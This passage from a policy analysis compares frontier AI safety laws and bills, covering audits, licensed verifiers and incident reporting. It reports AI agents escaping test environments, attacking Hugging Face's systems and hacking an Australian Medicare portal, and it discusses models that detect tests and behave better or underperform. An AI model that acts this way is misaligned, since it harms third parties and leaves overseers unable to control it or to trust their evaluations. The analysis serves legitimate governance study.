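| Who sees the document | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; Commerce gets the full text | The EU's AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary where needed to manage risk |

The last row shows a trade-off. The American approach relies on journalists, researchers and rival companies to read the framework and complain, while the European approach relies on a regulator, which can see more but may share little of it. Companies also have a reason to write a public document cautiously, since anyone can hold them to its exact words.

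### Two disputes over OpenAI's promises

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against rogue behaviour in place before releasing it. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which violates SB 53.

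OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI said in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time by itself.

This is a defensible way to design a framework, because a model that needs constant human direction has fewer chances to go rogue. OpenAI's timing is harder to defend. It wrote the rule, then released a model that arguably fell under it, along with a document explaining what the rule meant. A developer that can decide what its promise means when it releases a model is not very tightly bound by that promise.

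The dispute also shows that the law is useful, since The Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report because both were public. But it could not see what safeguards OpenAI had actually used. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem a few months earlier in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that SB 53 holds companies to their commitments without providing any systematic way to check them, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

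California's case against OpenAI is much larger. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

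Bonta enforces SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites two older statutes, on unfair competition and public nuisance. A court could also find that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which are a broader category than a published framework, without deciding whether it broke the framework. The lawsuit is therefore not in itself evidence that OpenAI breached SB 53. The state may have chosen the older laws partly for the remedies they allow. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Bonta wants a court order to make OpenAI stop its risky activities, while Gluck lists a civil penalty as the remedy for SB 53.

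OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Even if that is true, it would not excuse a company for telling the public that its tests were strictly controlled if they were not. The allegations remain unproven, but one of them supports the complaint about verification. The attorney general says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. If an official with subpoena power struggles to find out what happened inside a company, a watchdog group reading its website will struggle much more.

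### Should companies or the state set the standard?

SB 53 follows an approach known as "trust but verify". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, first outlined this approach. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the case for it in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check their claims. As disclosures accumulate, legislators learn which practices work and can write better laws.

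The main weakness of this approach is that it gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to run five named tests before each release, and another promises to conduct "appropriate evaluations". If each runs four tests, the first has broken its framework and risks a penalty, while the second has probably complied. Publication reduces this incentive somewhat, because critics can attack a vague framework, but no one can enforce a commitment that the company never made.

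*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, which Stanford Law School published in January 2026, scored SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found only partial or vague alignment. The result depends heavily on the choice of principles, which come from a framework for governing AI over its whole life cycle, a broader scope than SB 53 was meant to cover. The analysis also graded only the text of the law, so it could not measure whether companies behave more safely because of it.

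California's government now wants to move away from safety frameworks written by companies. In September 2026, after rejecting a tougher bill, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety plans, and their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would write minimum standards for "all AI companies" instead of leaving each firm to write its own. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

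Four outside experts advised on the report: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The proposals are not yet law. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom presented them as a blueprint for state legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

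A baseline for "all AI companies" would go further than SB 53, which requires frameworks only from large frontier developers. It would cover a small company with a dangerous model, but it would also burden thousands of firms whose products could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, unless the legislature required very little of them.

California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which his office describes as a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. The version that a California Assembly committee analysed would also have created a state commission to develop and publish AI safety standards. Such a commission could revise a standard much faster than the legislature could amend a statute.

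Advocacy groups want Congress to make a similar change. On 16 September 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for a law that would have the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted independent evaluations and a guarantee that states could go further than federal law (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

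Some of the signatories helped win laws requiring company-written frameworks but no longer consider those frameworks enough. They include Secure AI Project and Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who introduced the RAISE Act.

Their letter gives two kinds of reason, which support different remedies. The signatories say that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their own commitments. Audits would address that concern even if companies kept writing the commitments themselves. They also say that technology companies cannot be trusted to set rules for their own products, and only a government standard would address that concern. The Hugging Face case involves elements of both. If OpenAI ignored its own policies, as Bonta alleges, better checks might have prevented the attack. But if the policies allowed it to test dangerous models in a poorly secured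 environment, following them perfectly would not have helped.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said in August that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune suspected that the request might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. Mandatory standards tend to favour firms that can already meet them, which is a reason to examine OpenAI's requests closely but doesn't show that a standard would be harmful.

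A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows what the standard should require. The letter to the Senate does not specify its requirements. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, but on many questions there is little consensus. Researchers can describe good practice for protecting model weights because companies have protected valuable data for decades. They have much less experience to draw on when deciding how well a model must do on a biology test before it counts as dangerous, or how far to trust a safeguard that has survived a month of attempts to break it.

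Acting too early could also entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. If a state required one particular test, every new model might pass it within a year, or developers might train their models to do well on it without making them safer. Companies would still have to run the test, leaving fewer people to develop a better one.

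This argument is strong against fixed pass marks for dangerous capabilities, where knowledge changes quickly, but much weaker against basic rules on confining experimental models or recording who approved a release. A test environment that hundreds of agents can leave unnoticed is inadequate under any theory of AI risk. The state could set minimum rules on confinement and record-keeping now and still let companies choose their capability thresholds. Even Ziosi and colleagues, who defend SB 53, say that California should go further and will need stronger means of evaluating models and a response to AI that automates its own development.

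The FRONTIER Act is meant as a compromise between company-written and state-written standards. Companies would write their own frameworks, but the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for them within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary would review the regulations at least once a year, which partly addresses the concern about locking in bad rules. The bill requires only that the regulations address each topic in section 4. They could therefore be little more than a template with the same headings, or they could specify which tests a company must run and what it must do about the results. Congress would leave that choice to the Under Secretary, a Commerce Department official, and it would largely determine how much the regulations differ from a standard written by the companies themselves.

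The bill does include a general test of whether the very largest developers' precautions are good enough. These developers must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Licensed outside assessors would apply the test.

Weighing a model's expected harm against its benefits would be hard. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an incident causing $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 million, which the benefits of almost any successful model would outweigh. If there is the same chance that the model helps to kill a million people, and each life counts as $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the benefits might not outweigh it. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $100 million, and the benefits probably would. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities for a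 new model, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework.

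## Independent audits and government testing

Under the California and New York laws, outsiders can read a company's safety framework but cannot see whether the company follows it. An outside auditor could find out, but legislators and researchers use "audit" for several different checks, and a company can pass one and fail another.

Suppose a framework promises that the company will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A compliance auditor checks the records to see whether the company ran the tests before release. An adequacy assessor judges whether those tests could have detected the danger and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. A model tester tries to get dangerous help from the model directly. If the promised tests were too easy, a company that ran them would satisfy the compliance auditor but might not satisfy the other two.

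| Scheme | Did the company follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Is this model dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside audit | No outside audit | No required outside test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual third-party audit from 2028 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed verifier | Licensed verifier | Only as part of the verifier's work |
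| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Annual third-party audit of large developers | Licensed verifier, for very large developers | Only as part of the verifier's work |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | The AI Office can review | The AI Office can review | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Not covered | Not covered | Government tests, if the company agrees |

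### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to the section on frameworks, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. That section covers the company's own promises as well as transparency reports, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements about safety. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

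The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes or copies. This makes leaks less likely but also makes it harder for the auditor to show later what a document said.

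The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

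Those officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may keep its redactions even then. If a company blacks out the most damaging finding, the officials enforcing the law may not learn of it. The bill exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected some to reach officials. But the audit provisions do not require developers to hand them over.

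The first audit results may be slow to appear. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit report, only for publishing it once it is finished.

An audit of this kind would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could have seen which safeguards the company had used. The auditor would still have had to decide which reading of OpenAI's ambiguous framework was right, and the Illinois law gives no guidance on that. The law also does nothing about weak promises, and it may strengthen the incentive to make vague ones, since they make an audit easier to pass.

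### The audits that California and New York dropped

Neither of the other two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, requires an audit. Accounts conflict on this point, probably because both bills changed so much before enactment. Cooley says that neither law has the requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog in California or New York law" for the Illinois audit. DLA Piper (2026) likewise treats the audit as the one prominent difference between three otherwise very similar laws. The relevant New York text is the amended Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine identifies as S.8828, not the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025.

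The final texts still require a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A quick reader could mistake this for an audit requirement, but a company that gave outsiders a very small role could comply by saying so. Illinois has the same clause in addition to its audit requirement, so its legislators evidently did not think the two were equivalent.

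All three states let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal regime, but Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires that regime to include independent audits. Developers therefore cannot use the federal option to avoid Illinois's audit requirement.

### Licensed verifiers in the federal bills

The federal bills would go beyond checking compliance. They would have independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government, judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

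The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO to check whether its framework was adequate and whether it was following it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. CAISI would have licensed the IVOs.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, separates the tasks. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit from a third party, which would not need a licence. The audit terms closely follow the Illinois law, but the federal bill would give the auditor a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. Access to personnel could be important, since minutes may record that a safety committee approved a release when only its members can say whether they discussed it. Very large developers would also need an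 IVO. A company with $15 billion in AI spending but $4 billion in revenue over the past 36 months would need only the compliance audit, because the upper tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue.

Under the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, each applicant for an IVO license submits a plan setting out its own benchmarks, how it would prescribe corrections, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary judges adequacy against the bill's general test, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

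Once a developer hires it, an IVO works through a fixed sequence:

1. The developer gives the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must disclose any material limits on that access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough.
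4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report itself.

If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. These rules apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

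However, Section 5 does not forbid a developer from releasing a model that its IVO considers unacceptable. A developer would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the section sets no penalty for disagreeing with the report in its response, though the regulations might add one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* similarly criticizes the bill for leaving the decision to release a dangerous model with a company that has strong reasons to release it.

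The exception is when an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so almost any serious risk that exists today could count as "present". One IVO might therefore refer a model that another would only criticize in its next report.

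The bill's supporters like that it does not prescribe methods. Fathom, which backs the IVO model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their tests as the science develops, while the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that private specialists have more capacity than the Commerce Department, which would set licensing criteria and step in only when a risk was imminent.

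Under the July text, IVOs compete for the business of developers, who may prefer a verifier that asks fewer questions, so competition may not improve verification. Revocation is meant to correct for this. An IVO loses its licence if the models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its clients for years before its mistakes were discovered. The same rule gives a cautious IVO a reason to recommend every correction it can think of, since a recommendation on file protects its licence.

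The bill removes another form of pressure on IVOs by protecting them from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. There is a practical case for this protection, because few firms would risk being held responsible for a disaster that could cost billions of dollars. But it also means that the main penalty for a careless IVO is losing its licence.

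The system would also take time to build. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first usable licence to hire an IVO. If the Under Secretary took all 180 days and licensed a firm immediately afterwards, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment, and the first report might come six months later. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market to take years to develop, and objects that the bill would override state laws at once.

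### Tests by governments

Governments already test some frontier models. CAISI does so before release under voluntary agreements with five leading developers, but the agreements do not give it a veto. OpenAI has proposed making such tests mandatory, while the executive order of June 2026 kept early government access voluntary.

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, works in a similar way. It tests models with the developers' cooperation and publishes research on how to test them, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

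Government testers do not depend on developers for income, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a private firm would struggle to get. Their main difficulty is hiring, since people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. To address this, the Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, allowed it to collect fees from IVOs and large developers, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

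The FRONTIER Act moves the licensing work from CAISI to the new Under Secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no comparable budget or hiring powers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions and then gives it 180 days to produce all the required rules. A separate bill before the House Science Committee, H.R. 9363, would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation at the Commerce Department within 60 days. Congress could therefore create two AI security offices in one department, or one office with many duties and few staff.

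Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it weakens the rule most in areas with little outside expertise.

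### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The ban on financial interests may also miss some conflicts, because the bill does not define "financial interest". For example, a consulting firm might own no shares in a developer but earn far more from advising it than from auditing it.

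*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger protections. Auditors would disclose all their financial relationships and work under standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a favourable firm. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment schemes that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate, insure or certify AI systems and could gain business from an audit requirement. That is a reason for some caution about how many audits the paper recommends, but its independence rules would restrict those same organizations.

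One of their main ideas, an "auditor of auditors", comes from financial auditing, where companies have long paid their own auditors. They would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created that board in 2002, after auditors had approved misleading accounts at Enron and other companies. Its history suggests that a system in which clients pay can survive, but that the auditors need to be inspected. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary inspect IVOs. Illinois has no equivalent and does not license its auditors.

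AI auditors would lack several safeguards that exist in finance. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and investors can sue them for bad work. A large accounting firm also has many clients and can afford to lose one. An IVO might have only one or two, because so few companies qualify as very large developers. A firm that gets half its revenue from one client would still care about that client's opinion, even if a rule banned payment for good results.

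On 19 November 2026, Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The update would guarantee evaluators the access they need and have the government assign them to companies. Assignment would address conflicts of interest more directly than any rule against them, because a developer couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one.

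Letting the government assign evaluators also gives it more power over individual companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. An official who both licensed and assigned evaluators could send a friendly one to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival. Random assignment from a large enough pool of qualified firms would reduce that risk.

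### Too few auditors and no agreed method

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They find that most outside assessments today use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When a developer allows deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and has considerable influence over the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

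Four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general. At level 2, the suggested near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organization. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

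An Illinois audit might resemble level 2 in its access to internal documents and controls, but it would not assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate. An IVO with full access would come closer to level 2. Neither could reliably catch a company determined to deceive its auditor, so a signed certificate may lead readers to trust the reports more than they should.

The statutes also rely on standards that do not exist yet. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. Accountants already have such standards. Frontier AI auditors could borrow the general rules on gathering evidence and managing conflicts of interest, but they have no accepted procedure for deciding whether a safeguard against biological misuse is effective. Cooley similarly warns clients that an AI audit, unlike a familiar privacy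 or cybersecurity audit, requires them to substantiate complex judgments about catastrophic risk.

This affects compliance audits much less than assessments of adequacy. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a test, who approved a release and whether the weights were kept where the framework required. Illinois has therefore chosen the check auditors are best able to perform, and a first round of compliance audits would also train people for harder work. Waiting for complete standards before assessing adequacy would probably delay the standards too, since auditors are likely to develop them by trying out methods on real companies.

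The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix by law. Many of them work for the developers, and a strict waiting period would keep them out of auditing for a time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organizations form consortia or subcontract specialized parts of an audit, and that the field set up an accreditation programme. The FRONTIER Act allows subcontracting as long as the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

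Companies may be less open with auditors than the laws assume. Cooley warns developers that a report could become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if a developer routed its most worrying discussions through its lawyers, the record left for the auditor might make its problems look less serious than they are.

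Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or the way people use it changes. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. An annual Illinois report could describe a model that the company had already replaced. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports come closer to this proposal, although an IVO can issue one only if it learns that something has changed.

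### Models that recognize a test

Recent frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use, and some mention the test in their written reasoning. Clues may include an implausible story, an oddly empty computer system or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. This complicates audits because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a company's accounts do not change when a financial auditor examines them.

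If testers want to know whether a model will behave well, a model that detects the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If they want to know what it can do, it may perform below its ability. In both cases a bad result is still informative, because a model that helps with a cyberattack during a test plainly can do so. A good result is much harder to interpret. That weakens the case for making release depend on a single government test, because a good result is what would allow the release.

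Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use. They can also examine what happens inside the model, but this takes much deeper access than a customer has. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to see model internals and training processes, among other things. The FRONTIER Act's right of access to "systems" could cover these, while an Illinois auditor is entitled only to "materials".

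This affects compliance audits less, because they mostly examine people and records. But a compliance auditor can confirm that a company ran all its promised tests without knowing whether the model recognised them as tests. An IVO would have to consider that possibility when judging adequacy, and the most useful evidence may come from monitoring the model in use after release. The FRONTIER Act provides for "ongoing monitoring" by IVOs, but the Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify how much of a model's everyday use an IVO could observe.

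## Model reports, incident reports and whistleblowers

An auditor examines a developer once or twice a year. The rest of the time, a government depends on the reports the company publishes with each model, the reports it files when something goes wrong, and employees who speak up. A model report describes a product ready for customers, so it includes little about experiments. An incident report can cover an experiment, but only if the company noticed the failure and judged it serious enough to report. An employee can reveal a failure that the company misjudged or hid.

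### What developers publish with a model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to include these summaries, however large their models are.

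Even large developers have to publish only summaries. Readers may learn that a company tested whether its model would help with biological weapons and judged the risk low, but not what the testers asked or how often the model helped. Companies may put all this in the system cards they already publish. Illinois also requires large developers to use a machine-readable format, according to Latham & Watkins. That should make it easier to compare companies. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer's report to cover capabilities and risk assessments, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

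Companies update their models constantly, so it matters which updates require a new report. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois does not define a "substantial" change, and California leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. The bill text on Representative Trahan's website gives examples, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, which count if they make a new risk assessment necessary.

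California's redaction rules cover both safety frameworks and transparency reports. The federal bill would also allow redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could reasonably use that ground to hide the exact phrases that trigger a filter, but it could also use it to black out most of what a reader needs to judge whether a safeguard works.

### Models used only inside the company

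Internal use of a model does not require a transparency report, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins, a developer needs the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule. California keeps its summaries out of public records and restricts them to staff who need to see them.

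The summaries cover only assessments of catastrophic risk. If a company assesses an internal agent in March and the agent breaks into somebody's server in June, the next summary need not mention the break-in unless a new assessment discusses it. The state would have to learn of it from an incident report.

### What counts as an incident, and when to report it

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

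- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

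Illinois uses the same definition, which covers weight theft and loss of control only if they cause injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly used them for two years, the company might never have to report it. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition in both cases, so the company would have to report the theft as soon as it found out.

| Text | Can an incident without injury count? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
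|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only deception of the developer, or catastrophic property damage | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably as in California | 72 hours | State regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes, including weight theft and loss of control | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
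| EU code for general-purpose AI | Yes, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, the developer sends this notice to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. In Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it has finished investigating.

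The EU code sets deadlines for incident reports by type of harm, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows a developer to amend its first report but doesn't require it to. That is a poor fit for AI incidents, since a company may need weeks of reading logs to work out what an agent did.

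### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

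OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, saying it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency's staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

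Only SB 53 of the three state laws was in force at the time, and it almost certainly did not require a report. The breach injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and the published record does not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. California could then have forwarded the report to the federal government or to other parts of the state government. The statute does not mention foreign governments or require a developer to tell the victim.

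The New York and Illinois deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but the Illinois definition would also have excluded the breach, and New York's probably would have. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, it might have required a report to the Under Secretary by the same date, depending on whether the breach was a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could argue that the agent was doing its assigned task by means that nobody had approved. The Under Secretary could reply that an agent that hacks a government server on its own initiative is out of control in any ordinary sense. The second argument seems stronger, but the bill should define the term because a company would have only 72 hours to decide whether to report.

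Under the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, a report would have been due at the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August. It is unclear whether the code covers a breach in Australia by a model that OpenAI was using only internally.

None of these deadlines would have shortened the longest delay, because each starts only when the developer finds out about the incident. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened.

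### The July escape

The two OpenAI models that compromised systems at Hugging Face in July had escaped a test environment and reached the internet, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that Hugging Face told the public about the attack five days before OpenAI did.

This is a clearer case of lost control than the Medicare breach, but it caused no reported injury, so SB 53 probably did not require a report either. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the FRONTIER Act as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever any model breaks out of its test environment. Its author is not a lawyer and wants Congress to write that reading into the definition.

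Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The California governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents like these. The incidents did much to persuade legislators that AI needs regulation, but the only American incident-reporting law for frontier models then in force probably didn't cover most of them.

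### Near misses and trivial reports

In November the governor's office recommended that California expand incident reporting. One way would be to cover near misses, such as a model that escapes its test environment but is stopped by a firewall before it reaches anyone else's systems. A near miss can expose the same weakness as a disaster, and there are many more near misses to learn from.

Another way would be to cover incidents that a developer should have known about. If developers must report only the incidents they discover, they have a reason not to look, because a developer that monitors its agents badly has fewer incidents to report than a careful rival. Under a "should have known" rule, the reporting period in the Medicare case might have started in June. But a regulator or court would have to decide how closely a company must watch billions of runs, and no accepted standard exists.

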